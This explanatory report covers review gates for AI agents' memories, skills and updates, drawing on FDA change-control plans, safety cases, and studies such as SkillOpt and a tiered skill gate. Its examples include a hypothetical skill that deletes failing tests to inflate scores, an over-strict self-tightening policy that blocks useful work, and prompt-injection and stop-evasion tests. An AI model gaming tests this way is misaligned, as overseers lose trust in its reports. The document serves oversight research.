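# Re-assessing an AI agent's memories, skills and updates before they become the default

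## What an agent accumulates, and what promotion means

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model reads and writes text, and the software gives it instructions, passes its requests to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the results until the task ends. Engineers call the surrounding prompts, tools and code the *harness*. A *session* is one run of the agent, from the user's opening request to the end of the conversation. By itself, the model carries nothing from one session to the next, because its weights (the numbers that training produced) don't change and it loses the text it had in view.

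Developers have built ways around this forgetting. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for instance, begins every session with a fresh context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. It then loads instructions that the user wrote and notes that Claude wrote from the user's corrections and preferences. *Accumulated state* means whatever an agent keeps from earlier sessions that changes its later behaviour. It makes agents more useful, but it also means that an agent may no longer behave as it did when it was tested. A company that tested an agent with an empty store in January may by June be running the same model with two hundred notes and procedures that no tester has seen. Change control for agents means requiring such additions to pass a review or a test before future sessions load them.

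### Four kinds of state

Surveys divide an agent into roughly the same parts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists a model, a context (prompt and memory), a set of tools, and an architecture that fixes the order of steps. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent at step *t* as $A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)$, for model parameters, memory, tools and skills, and workflow, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) has a matching list. A slightly different division is more useful for change control because it is based on what a reviewer would have to inspect: memories, skills, harness edits and weight updates.

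Memories are records of facts, events and preferences. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides memory handling into formation, evolution and retrieval. In formation, the agent extracts possible entries from what happened. In evolution, the system merges entries, resolves conflicts and discards some entries. In retrieval, it brings relevant entries back for the agent to use. Because evolution changes existing entries, the store can change even when the agent has learned nothing new.

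A *skill* is a stored procedure, in text or code, that the agent can load and reuse. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), each skill is a folder containing a written description, helper scripts and prompts. Harness edits change the system prompt, the tool definitions or the order of steps, so they can affect every task at once. Weight updates retrain the model itself. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies weights as internal memory and stores of text and indexes as external memory. Reviewers can read changes to text but not changes to weights. Retraining is also expensive, which is why, according to *Memento-Skills*, most deployed agents run on frozen models.

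The same content can fall under different kinds depending on where it is stored. Chen and colleagues trace one instruction, to pick the fastest option for this user even at a higher price, through several places it might be stored. On a web page, it is an unverified claim. As a stored preference, it shapes replies to one person. As a workflow rule, it can steer many later tasks, and as a template for a tool call, it may affect purchases and bookings. Under Gao and colleagues' definition, an update must persist and change how the agent later acts.

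### Voyager and its single check

The usual historical starting point is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It connected GPT-4 to the game through a programming interface and never altered the model's weights, so it learned only by storing programs. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's inventory and surroundings, then wrote a program for it. The game ran the program, and the error messages and game feedback went back into the prompt for another try. After each try, a second instance of GPT-4 acted as critic and judged from the agent's situation whether the task had succeeded. If it had, the system stored the program in a skill library with a description of what it did. For each new task, the system added the five most relevant skills to the prompt. The agent moved on to a different task after four rounds without success.

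When Wang and colleagues removed the check, the number of distinct items the agent discovered fell by 73 per cent. The check also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. The library also helped AutoGPT, a separate agent program that ran on GPT-4 too. Without the library, AutoGPT failed all three attempts at each of four new tasks in a fresh world. With it, AutoGPT made a compass twice, a diamond pickaxe once and a golden sword once, but never collected a bucket of lava. Four successes in twelve attempts is a tiny sample, but the experimenters used the same underlying model in both conditions and added the stored programs in the second.

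Voyager's critic checked only whether a skill completed its own target task. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in the Tencent study *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, object that the system never checked whether the skill made the agent worse at other tasks. They also group Voyager with systems that admit everything, which is a little harsh, since Voyager did keep out programs that failed its check. They are right on the main point, because a program could pass and still cause a *regression*, where the agent fails a task it handled before. In Minecraft, a regression wastes some prompts.

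### From draft to default

More is at stake when agents work on company software. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test suite. The agent finds that the tests fail because the local database is missing a column. It runs the project's migration script, which updates the database's structure, then sees that the tests pass and reports back. So far, nothing has changed for any other session.

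The agent, or a background process that reads its transcript, now drafts a skill, which is a short file with a name, a condition for use (tests fail with a missing-column error) and a procedure (run the migration script, then rerun the tests). The draft is a *candidate*, a proposed change that future sessions do not yet load, and it is stored where they cannot read it. For example, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an experimental feature called *Auto Memory* that scans the transcripts of past sessions, drafts memory changes as patch files and procedures as skill files, and holds them all in an inbox until the user approves or discards them. Shang and colleagues start each new skill in a tier they call Cold, where it is on record but invisible to the agent, and describe admission as "an explicit promotion decision rather than a write".

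The system then compares the candidate with the *incumbent*, the approved version of the state that sessions load now. It runs the agent with and without the new skill on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in producing the skill. A person or a second model may also read the text. In this example, a careful reader would notice that the skill does not specify which database to migrate, a problem the replay could easily miss. The agent drew a correct lesson from one case but wrote it down too broadly. The migration is harmless on a developer's laptop, but on a database that several teams share, it changes the structure for all of them.

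*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, 2026) describes a gate that can promote a candidate memory, reject it or mark it as needs-review. *Promotion* makes the candidate part of the default for future sessions. Rejection keeps it out, and needs-review sends it to a person, who in this example might add the words "local database only" and promote the narrower version. Promoting the broad version would be a *false promotion*, which means promoting a candidate that is wrong, harmful or outside its valid scope. The gate tries to avoid false promotions by estimating how independent the supporting evidence is, searching for counterevidence and assigning each memory a scope.

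Chen and colleagues set out the same sequence formally. A proposal mechanism turns the record of a session into a set of candidates. A selection policy picks one, $\delta^{*}_t$, or none, using an estimate of its usefulness, $\hat{u}_t$, and a separate condition, $c_t$, that represents the safety and authorisation evidence. An update operator then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice, which yields the next version of the agent, $A_{t+1}$. $\hat{u}_t$ and $c_t$ are kept separate because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The migration skill repaired the tests, which is good evidence that it was useful in that session but does not authorise its use on every database. Chen and colleagues similarly separate permission to keep a promoted object from permission for what it may later influence. In practice, the reach of a promoted skill depends on how sessions load it.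 Voyager retrieved five skills at a time, whereas Shang and colleagues put the whole approved set into the agent's system prompt, so one bad entry is present in every task.

Most agents have no such sequence. According to Shang and colleagues, the common design removes duplicates and admits everything else, so a skill from one round of work affects the next. The notes that Claude Code writes for itself also load at the start of every conversation, although its documentation warns that Claude treats them as context, not enforced configuration, and points users to a separate mechanism for blocking an action. *Memento-Skills* does some checking. After a failed task, it rewrites the skill most responsible, runs a generated test case through the new version, and restores the old one if a judge model fails the result. But when no stored skill fits a task, the system can write one, add it to the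 library and run it immediately. Immediate writing lets the agent improve at once, without anyone having to review an inbox. But Shang and colleagues also found that the agent stopped solving some tasks as unvetted skills accumulated.

### Why an earlier test result can lapse

Testing a model with an empty store, or with one whose contents are known, shows how that combination of model and store performs. Changing the store can change the result. Shang and colleagues froze a pool of 37 skills built up by an agent running on one model, Hy3, and loaded it into Hy3 and four other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without retraining any of them. On 25 command-line tasks that were not used to build the pool, success rates rose for all five models, by 8 to 16 percentage points over a baseline of three hand-written skills. That is only two to four more successes per model, so the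 size of the gain is uncertain, though its direction was consistent. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly released model, rose from 36 to 52 per cent. Users will welcome that gain, but an evaluation that recorded the lower figure would no longer describe the agent with its new skills.

This matters most for an *inability claim*, a documented argument that a system cannot do a specified dangerous thing, such as break into a server or help someone build a biological weapon. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability arguments as core to the safety cases of the time, the structured arguments developers use to justify releasing a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents the claim that the system is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument then divides into capability red lines, with evidence that the system crosses none of them.

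*Safety Cases* (2024) gives the argument step by step. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways in which the system or its users could cause disaster. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run, chosen so that a system that fails them could not cause those disasters. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training, for example on human demonstrations). The developer also argues that fine-tuning would have brought out any hidden ability and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. The argument also assumes that systems will stay incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window".

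Much of that premise held automatically for a model that did not change in deployment, but it has to be justified for an agent with accumulated state. The document must identify the store that the agent had loaded during the tests. It must also bound what later additions could do, perhaps by testing the agent with the most helpful store that a red team can assemble, or by showing a wide margin of safety. *Safety Cases* suggests measuring performance on easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far the system is below the danger threshold. Finally, the document must name the changes that would require a new assessment. The fine-tuning tests already give some assurance about later additions, since a model that fails after training on worked demonstrations will probably fail after reading a page of advice. They give much less assurance about a skill that contains working code, because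 the code can do the part that the model cannot.

A developer who relies on the approval process to keep out dangerous skills is making a control argument, not an inability argument. *Safety Cases* uses the term control argument for a claim that relies on restrictions imposed by the developer, whereas an inability argument should hold with every restriction removed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) words its own example to hold "regardless of how it is modified or used". An author who cannot honestly write that needs evidence of how reliably the approval process works.

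### What every gate has to settle

A *gate* is a rule that blocks promotion until specified evidence or approval exists. Gate designs vary widely, but each must settle five questions, even if only by default.

1. The unit it judges. Single items are the easiest to inspect, and Gemini CLI puts each candidate before the user separately. Batches save work, but Shang and colleagues point out that a system which scores its whole harness once a round cannot trace a change in the score to any one skill. A test of the whole store can catch skills that are harmless alone and conflict when loaded together.
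2. The evidence. Voyager relied on the task that produced the skill, *Memento-Skills* generates a fresh test case, and Shang and colleagues replay held-out tasks and add a format check and a model's reading of the text. A person's judgement of a draft is evidence too.
3. The decider. This may be a fixed rule, a model, the user, or someone whose job is safety. In Voyager a second instance of the model that had written the program passed judgement on it.
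4. What happens when evidence is missing. An unread draft in Gemini CLI's inbox stays there, so silence means no; where every write takes effect at once, silence means yes. Ties need a rule as well. Shang and colleagues let a skill past their first gate if the agent does no worse with it, because a noisy test can hide a small benefit, and then require a measured improvement before sessions load it.
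5. The record. Chen and colleagues want it to include the candidate's source, the versions of the evaluator and the objective, the evidence of authorisation, and the alternatives that lost. Existing skill libraries, Shang and colleagues report, do not even note which skills were in view when the agent wrote a new one, so nobody can later find what a bad skill has influenced.

Designers disagree about where to put the most effort. Some would approve kinds of change in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices, so that an update within agreed limits needs no new decision. Others would test each candidate against the current version before it takes effect. A third group would first release a change to a small share of users or sessions (a *canary release*), watch the results, and return to an earlier approved version (a *rollback*) if they are bad.

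## The case for approving kinds of change in advance

Suppose 200 engineers use a coding agent and each engineer's sessions produce one draft skill or memory a day. At five minutes a draft, reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours a day. Either the reviewers fall behind and useful fixes wait in the queue, or they start to skim. Advance approval avoids this by having a reviewer decide once which kinds of change the system may make, which tests each change must pass and what score counts as a pass. An update of an approved kind takes effect once it passes its tests, without a new decision. Any other kind of change needs a full review.

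Approving kinds of change in advance has advantages besides speed. When the reviewer fixes the pass mark before any candidate exists, developers can't argue it down for a candidate that narrowly failed. The developer also has to work out beforehand what is likely to change, and reviewers have time left for unusual cases. Delay also does harm, because an agent keeps making the mistake that a waiting update would correct. An article in the National Law Review claimed that reviewing each change to an AI medical device as it occurs "would be impossible to monitor and assess". That is a fair description of an agent that writes notes after every session, though it is overstated for a device that its manufacturer retrains once a year.

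### From locked algorithms to section 515C

Medical-device regulators have worked out this approach in the most detail. To sell a device in the United States, a manufacturer usually makes a marketing submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a significant later change generally requires another. This suits a *locked* algorithm, which stays fixed until the manufacturer releases a new version, but works less well for machine learning, because a model that could improve with each new batch of patient data has to wait for a new authorisation each time. In a discussion paper of April 2019, FDA proposed authorising a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) together with the device, as it recounts in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The manufacturer would submit the plan, which lists later changes and the method for testing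 them.

Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA explains that under this section a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with an approved or cleared plan, even if the change would otherwise require one. FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device stops working as intended. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, FDA staff noted that section 515C covers all types of device, with or without AI, and that plans are optional.

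FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices on 4 December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced it in August 2025 and keeps the same three-part plan. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance covers three routes to market: premarket approval for the highest-risk devices, 510(k) clearance for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and De Novo for new types of device with lower risk. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, but the statute and quality-system regulations behind them are.

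### What a plan contains

One hypothetical example in FDA's 2024 guidance is a patient monitor for intensive care. Its software reads the patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms and still catches real emergencies.

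The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. It names three suitable types: improvements in measured performance, new sources or types of input (such as another make of scanner), and use in a particular subgroup of the device's existing patients. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also expects most plans to leave the device's stated indications unchanged, because it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would still be safe and effective for a different purpose.

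The *modification protocol* sets out the method in four components. The first, on data, covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new cases and keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. FDA also asks how the manufacturer prevents bias when it reuses a test set, since developers learn something about the set from each result. The second covers retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data. The third covers the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for evaluating performance. The fourth is the update procedure, which explains how the new version reaches users, how they learn what has changed and how the manufacturer will watch for harm afterwards. In its checklist for this component, FDA asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

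For the patient monitor, the plan sets two acceptance criteria. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the device detects) must stay within a margin $z$ of the original device's. If $s_0$ is the original sensitivity and $s_1$ the retrained model's, the usual statistical test requires the whole confidence interval for $s_1 - s_0$ to lie above $-z$. Suppose the margin is two percentage points (an invented number, since FDA leaves it open) and the estimated loss is half a point. The model passes if the interval runs from −1.7 to +0.7. If the interval runs from −3 to +2, the model may be just as good, but it fails because the test included too few patients to rule out a loss larger than the margin. The burden of proof is therefore on the manufacturer, which has to keep the old version if it tests too little.

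FDA wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Otherwise, small losses in performance could each pass when compared only with the previous version, yet add up to a large one. The tests must also cover features that the change might affect unintentionally. A table links every planned change to its methods, so a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

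In the third part, the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and explains how the tests keep those risks under control. The assessment must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This is manageable for three planned changes, but nobody could examine by hand every combination of an agent's two hundred stored skills.

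### Automatic changes, local changes and missed criteria

A plan can allow software to install its own updates, which FDA also calls continuous learning. FDA has not ruled this out for any class of device, but it considers such plans more complex and recommends discussing them early. It also suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. The plan must distinguish *global* changes, which are the same on every device, from *local* ones, which adapt a device to a hospital or a patient. For local changes, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify them, and the labelling should describe site-specific differences for users. Much of what an agent accumulates is also local, such as one user's preferences or the layout of one company's code.

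If a retrained model misses a criterion, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and leaving the change out. FDA permits another test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A manufacturer will probably need a new submission to make a listed change by a different method or to alter the plan itself, so it can't make a failed update pass by simply editing the threshold. Under US law, a departure from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

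In a second scenario for the patient monitor, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned, and the false-alarm rate and sensitivity stay the same. The developers then notice that the new model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one couldn't do, and they want to advertise this. FDA concludes that they need a new submission, because the plan did not mention prediction and contained no method for testing it.

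That is a sensible answer for a device with a label, but it depends on the developers noticing the new ability and wanting to make a claim about it. The planned tests measured false alarms and sensitivity, and neither measure would have revealed the change. In a hospital this matters fairly little, because the monitor can only sound its alarm. An agent can use a new ability as soon as it has one, even if nobody has advertised it.

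FDA recommends that a plan's public summary describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates, but manufacturers may withhold trade secrets. A hospital may therefore know roughly how its monitor can change but be unable to check the tests. By December 2024, most of the submissions with plans that FDA had reviewed were for machine-learning devices, so the agency has some experience with systems that learn from data, though only in products that do narrow tasks.

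### Parallels in EU law and IT operations

The EU AI Act has a similar, shorter rule. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

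The Act requires less outside scrutiny of the plan than FDA does. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, whereas FDA staff read a PCCP before they authorise it. The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in the National Law Review, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

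IT departments have long used a simpler form of advance approval. In ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, a *standard change* is a low-risk change that staff understand well and have fully documented, so they can carry it out without asking permission each time. A typical example is setting up a new employee's account. Approvers can allow this because they have usually seen the same procedure succeed many times. A newly written skill has no such record, even if a hundred earlier skills used the same file format.

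### How far the medical model carries over

A PCCP works because the device has a fixed intended use and the manufacturer can measure whether the device still serves it. Some agents also meet these conditions, such as those in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which respond to faults in industrial equipment. The tutorial recommends fixing the exact version of the language model, logging that version with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded faults whenever the model changes. An update passes if a validator accepts the new answers, even if their wording is different. An engineer can list the faults that matter and say what a safe response looks like, so a reviewer could approve "model updates that pass this replay" as a kind of change.

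The tutorial also notes that providers of cloud models may change them without notice, a problem that the maker of a patient monitor rarely has. A plan for an agent therefore has to cover changes that the operator didn't make and may not know about, which is a good reason to exclude any model whose version isn't pinned.

For a general-purpose agent, the first difficulty is writing the description of modifications. The next skill might concern database repairs, travel bookings or tax forms, and the reviewer can't name a test for a task that nobody has thought of yet. Approving "new skills" as a kind of change would specify their file format but not what they do. FDA requires changes to be specific and testable, so the plan couldn't include such a broad category, and most of what makes an agent useful would fall outside it.

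*Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) recommends that banks approve each material change to an approved agent workflow when it arises, not in advance. When a bank switches to another model, rearranges its network of agents or opens the system to new users, developers must test the change and departments such as Risk and Compliance must approve it. Developers should also retest any problems that users or monitoring found earlier. This is more cautious than a PCCP, but a bank still has to decide beforehand which changes are too small to count as material. Treating every stored note as material would create the reading queue described above, while a bank that treats none as material has in effect approved them all in advance, without the tests a PCCP would require.

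### An agent that can only make its own rules stricter

Nobody appears to have published a PCCP for a language-model agent. The closest design is probably Antaḥkaraṇa, an agent runtime described in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026). For each proposed action, a component called the control ring receives a score for how novel and risky the action is and returns one of four verdicts, from allow to hard block. If it allows the action, it issues a single-use token for that action alone. The components that affect the outside world act only with a matching token.

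The runtime can propose changes only to the rules in its own policy, such as a threshold or a blocked category. The proposal format enforces this limit, since it has no way to refer to the tests or the verifier that will judge the proposal. A fixed pipeline works out whether a proposal makes the policy stricter or looser, whatever the proposer claims, and reruns earlier safety tests. Stricter changes that pass may take effect automatically, but looser ones always need a person's approval. The pipeline also compares each proposal's predicted effect on recorded cases with the measured effect, and closes the proposal if they don't match. In the demonstration, the runtime responded to some near misses by lowering, from 0.80 to 0.59, the risk score at which it notifies someone, and the change took effect without human approval.

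This design resembles a PCCP. The proposal format serves as the description of modifications, the pipeline is the protocol, and a failed test keeps the change out. The design is stronger in one respect, because the runtime is built so that it can't express a forbidden change, whereas a manufacturer could depart from its PCCP and face the legal consequences afterwards. But no outside body approved the limits or the tests.

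The developers also checked the token system on a small scale by modelling the coordination logic as a finite set of states and having a program check all 291 states the model can reach. In none of them did an action go ahead without a valid token, did a token work twice, or did an agent keep acting in later steps after a supervisor had stopped it. The developers then broke the model on purpose in three ways. The checker found an action without a valid token in four steps, a reused token in five and an agent that kept acting after being stopped in eight. These results show that the checker can detect such failures and doesn't simply report success every time.

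*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* acknowledges that its result is narrow. The check covers a bounded model of the coordination logic but not the learned function that produces the risk score. If that function gives a dangerous action a low score, the control ring still issues a valid token and all 291 states remain correct. The model also accepted a million execution traces, but these were synthetic, so they are weak evidence about live use. The containment argument applies to the specification of the self-improving component, and the developers have not verified its full implementation.

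They also graded their own results. In one test the runtime blocked all 432 attacks that tried to plant instructions in the agent's input. Even if those attacks were a random sample of what the agent will meet, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.7 per cent. Real attackers also adapt to the defence they face.

Letting stricter changes through automatically also means that, without a person to loosen the rules, the policy can only get stricter. It may eventually block useful work or send so many notifications that people stop reading them. The developers' own tests are somewhat reassuring. On three held-out sets of recorded cases, the adjusted policy cut missed detections from 50, 58 and 67 per cent to zero and raised no false alarms. A live deployment with a fixed limit on false alarms would be a better test. The developers had planned one but had not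 completed it when they published.

The rule also requires that changes can be ranked from looser to stricter. This is possible for thresholds and lists of blocked actions, but not for most memories and skills. The database-migration skill from the earlier example changes what the agent does within the written policy but not the policy itself, so a gate that checks only for loosening would let it through.

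### A sketch of a plan for the coding agent

The following example plan uses invented details and numbers. It covers an agent that repairs failing tests in one company's code. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on the developer's laptop, and has no access to shared databases or live services.

| Change | Treatment | Test before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about one repository, such as the command that runs its tests | Automatic, for that repository only | A script checks the fact against the current code |
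| A skill that uses only tools the agent already has, inside the sandbox | Automatic, for one team | Held-out repair tasks, plus tasks in which the agent should stop and ask |
| A new entry on the list of blocked commands | Automatic, for all teams | Held-out repair tasks |
| A new tool, password or network address; an edit to the system prompt; a new model | Outside the plan | Full review |
| Any change to the plan, its tests or its pass marks | Outside the plan | Full review |

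A new model falls outside the plan because the same skills can help one model more than another, as Shang and colleagues found in an experiment. Testing the skills on the old model would therefore leave their effect on the new one uncertain.

The protocol would keep 400 repair tasks where neither the agent nor the process that drafts skills can read them. Once a week it would run the agent on these tasks with all the new candidates loaded, and compare the results with those from the current store and the store the reviewer originally approved. The success rate must not fall more than five percentage points below either. If two versions disagree on one task in ten, 400 paired tasks give a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is precise enough for a five-point margin but far too imprecise for a one-point margin. A single new failure on a stop-and-ask task keeps the whole batch out until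 someone finds the cause. Sessions load the approved batch from the following Monday, engineers receive a list of what changed, and the previous store remains available for a rollback.

The impact assessment is the weakest part. FDA expects a manufacturer to discuss how its planned changes affect one another, but here nobody knows what the skills will contain. The plan can only require tests of the store as a whole and cap the number of additions, at say fifty, before a full reassessment. A developer who relies on an inability claim would need a cap low enough for the claim's safety margin to cover that many unknown skills, and it isn't obvious how to calculate that number.

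The migration skill fails to name a database, but this does little damage under the plan because a session in the sandbox can reach only the database on the developer's own laptop. If the plan had instead allowed "skills that are safe for shared systems", a person or a model would have had to read each draft to decide whether it qualified, and drafts would again have had to wait in a queue. Advance approval for agents is therefore most convincing where software can enforce the limits as permissions.

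Limiting permissions still leaves many harmful changes possible. A skill could teach the agent to delete a failing test instead of repairing the code. The agent would need no new tool for this and would never leave the sandbox, and the damage would reach customers only after an engineer had accepted the change. If the held-out tasks count a repair as successful whenever the remaining tests pass, the skill would even improve the agent's score. A reviewer who had approved this kind of skill change months earlier would have had no reason to check for deleted tests.

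## The case for testing each candidate before it takes effect

The skill that deletes failing tests is fairly easy to catch once it exists as a draft. A tester lets the agent use it on a repair task, then restores the deleted tests and runs them, and the repair fails. The tester can examine the draft directly instead of predicting what the agent might write. However, testing delays the change. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, that an agent that adopts a change early can use fresh feedback but may rely on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader tests but postpones the benefit. They also warn that a correct repair can leave behind an overgeneralised memory, as happened with the migration skill.

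The main argument for testing candidates before promotion, rather than promoting everything and deleting whatever turns out badly, is that agents draw on existing skills when they write new ones. Suppose an agent promotes a skill in March that contains a wrong rule for resolving conflicts between two versions of a file. In April it drafts two more skills on related subjects and copies the rule into both. Deleting the March skill in May leaves the rule in the other two. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem for agent state in general. For example, a workflow that copied a user's stored preference can keep following the old version after the user corrects it. Before promotion, nothing has been copied from a candidate, so rejecting it is enough to keep its mistake out of later skills.

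### SkillOpt's rule

The simplest test compares two average scores. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, a study from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, improve a single skill document in roughly the way that engineers train a neural network, except that they edit text and leave the model's weights alone. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current document. A second model, the optimiser, reads the transcripts in groups, looks for errors that recur, and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. By default, the system applies at most four edits in one step. It then runs the agent with the edited document on a separate set of selection tasks, $D$. If $r(s,x)$ is the score, between 0 and 1, on task $x$ with document $s$, the average is

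$$J(s) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} r(s,x)$$

and the edited version $s'$ replaces $s$ only if $J(s') > J(s)$. A tie keeps the old document. The optimiser sees the rejected edits, and how much each lowered the score, when it makes its next proposals, so it can avoid repeating them. A third set of tasks plays no part in these decisions and supplies the final score.

With GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, the average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.8 per cent without a skill to 82.3 per cent with the finished skill document. The system accepted only one to four edits per benchmark, and each finished document was under 2,000 tokens, which a person can read in a few minutes. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the system accepted one edit, and the score was 39 points higher than with no skill. However, that run began from a 145-token skill, so the edit may not account for the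 whole gain.

Yang and colleagues credit the gate with keeping harmful edits from piling up. Their results are consistent with this, but they never tested the procedure without the gate. Their component tests removed the limit on edits, the list of rejected edits and a slower update at the end of each pass through the training tasks. The study therefore shows that the whole procedure works and that most proposed edits fail the test, but not how much worse the document would have become if every edit had been accepted.

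Later systems use similar rules. *SkillSpec* (2026) and *MedSkill-E²* (2026) also require a strictly higher score on held-out tasks. By default, *MedSkill-E²* runs each task three times and averages the results before comparing versions. *Branch2Skill* (2026) tracks several measures and rejects a candidate if any of them falls, but accepts one that leaves them all unchanged.

All these rules compare averages, so they can accept an edit that makes the agent worse at some tasks. If, out of a hundred tasks, an edit lets the agent solve seven it used to fail but makes it fail five it used to solve, the score rises by two points and the edit is accepted. *SAGE* (2026) criticises SkillOpt's rule for using only the total score and for ignoring random variation between runs. The rules also depend on the score measuring the right thing. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), the score rewarded harmful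 tasks, so the acceptance rule could keep an edit that made the agent better at them.

### Three tiers and a joint test

SkillOpt maintains one document for one kind of task. An agent that collects dozens of separate skills needs a gate that also checks how they affect one another. Shang and colleagues built such a gate, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 difficult tasks. An agent carries out each task on a real command line in an isolated container, and a program checks the result. The agent learned from 50 of the tasks, the gate tested candidates on another 14, and the remaining 25 were reserved for a final test.

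Each new skill starts in the Cold tier and has to pass three checks to reach the *Warm* tier:

- **Format.** A program confirms that the file has a name, a condition for use and a body.
- **Replay.** The agent attempts the 14 tasks with and without the new skill, on top of the skills it already has. The skill fails if the success rate falls.
- **Meaning.** A language model reads the text for invented facts, unsafe operations and contradictions with existing skills.

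The migration skill would probably pass the replay, because each container has its own database and running the migration there harms nobody. Only a review of the skill's text is likely to stop it.

Skills that pass these checks one at a time can still conflict. Write $g(A)$ for the change in the success rate when the agent loads a set of skills $A$ on top of its current ones. Skills $a$ and $b$ are individually harmless but conflict if

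$$g(\{a\}) \ge 0, \qquad g(\{b\}) \ge 0, \qquad g(\{a,b\}) < 0.$$

Suppose the coding agent has a skill for restoring the local database from a saved copy before every test run, so that leftover data can't affect the results. Under the migration skill, it adds a missing column and reruns the tests. Each skill works well alone, but with both loaded, the agent adds the column, restores the old database before the rerun, and gets the same missing-column error.

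Fifteen candidates have 32,768 possible subsets, too many to test. Shang and colleagues therefore build the *Hot* tier, the only one that sessions load, one skill at a time. The tier starts empty. At each step, the system adds the Warm skill with the largest estimated gain and keeps it only if the measured success rate on the 14 tasks rises. It stops when no remaining skill helps. They present this as a practical shortcut with no guarantee of finding the best set. The method will leave out two skills that are useful only in combination, and it can't detect a conflict that none of the 14 tasks triggers.

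The small number of tasks raises another doubt. Each measurement averages three replays of 14 tasks, so the success rate can only change in steps of 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points. If each of the 37 skills in the final Hot tier had raised the same success rate by at least one step, the total rise would have been at least 88 points. That is hardly possible for an agent that already solved a third or more of similar tasks with three simple skills. Perhaps the selection started over in each round with that round's candidates, in which case the joint test never covered the whole pool. Otherwise, random variation must have produced some of the gains.

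### The runs with and without the gate

For comparison, Shang and colleagues ran the same agent with no gate, so every new skill went straight into its prompt. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted each of the 50 learning tasks three times and wrote skills from its transcripts. With only its three initial hand-written skills, it solved 46 per cent.

| Round | Success without gate | Skills loaded | Success with gate | Skills loaded |
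|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The agent improved in every round with the gate, but without it the agent improved for three rounds and then lost most of its gains. The gated agent did slightly worse in round two, perhaps because the gate had also rejected some useful skills, but by round five it was 22 points ahead with about a fifth as many skills. In the ungated run, success fell most on hard tasks. On the 17 tasks that the benchmark rates as hard, it fell from 53 per cent in round two to 35 per cent in round five, while the gated agent ended at 59 per cent.

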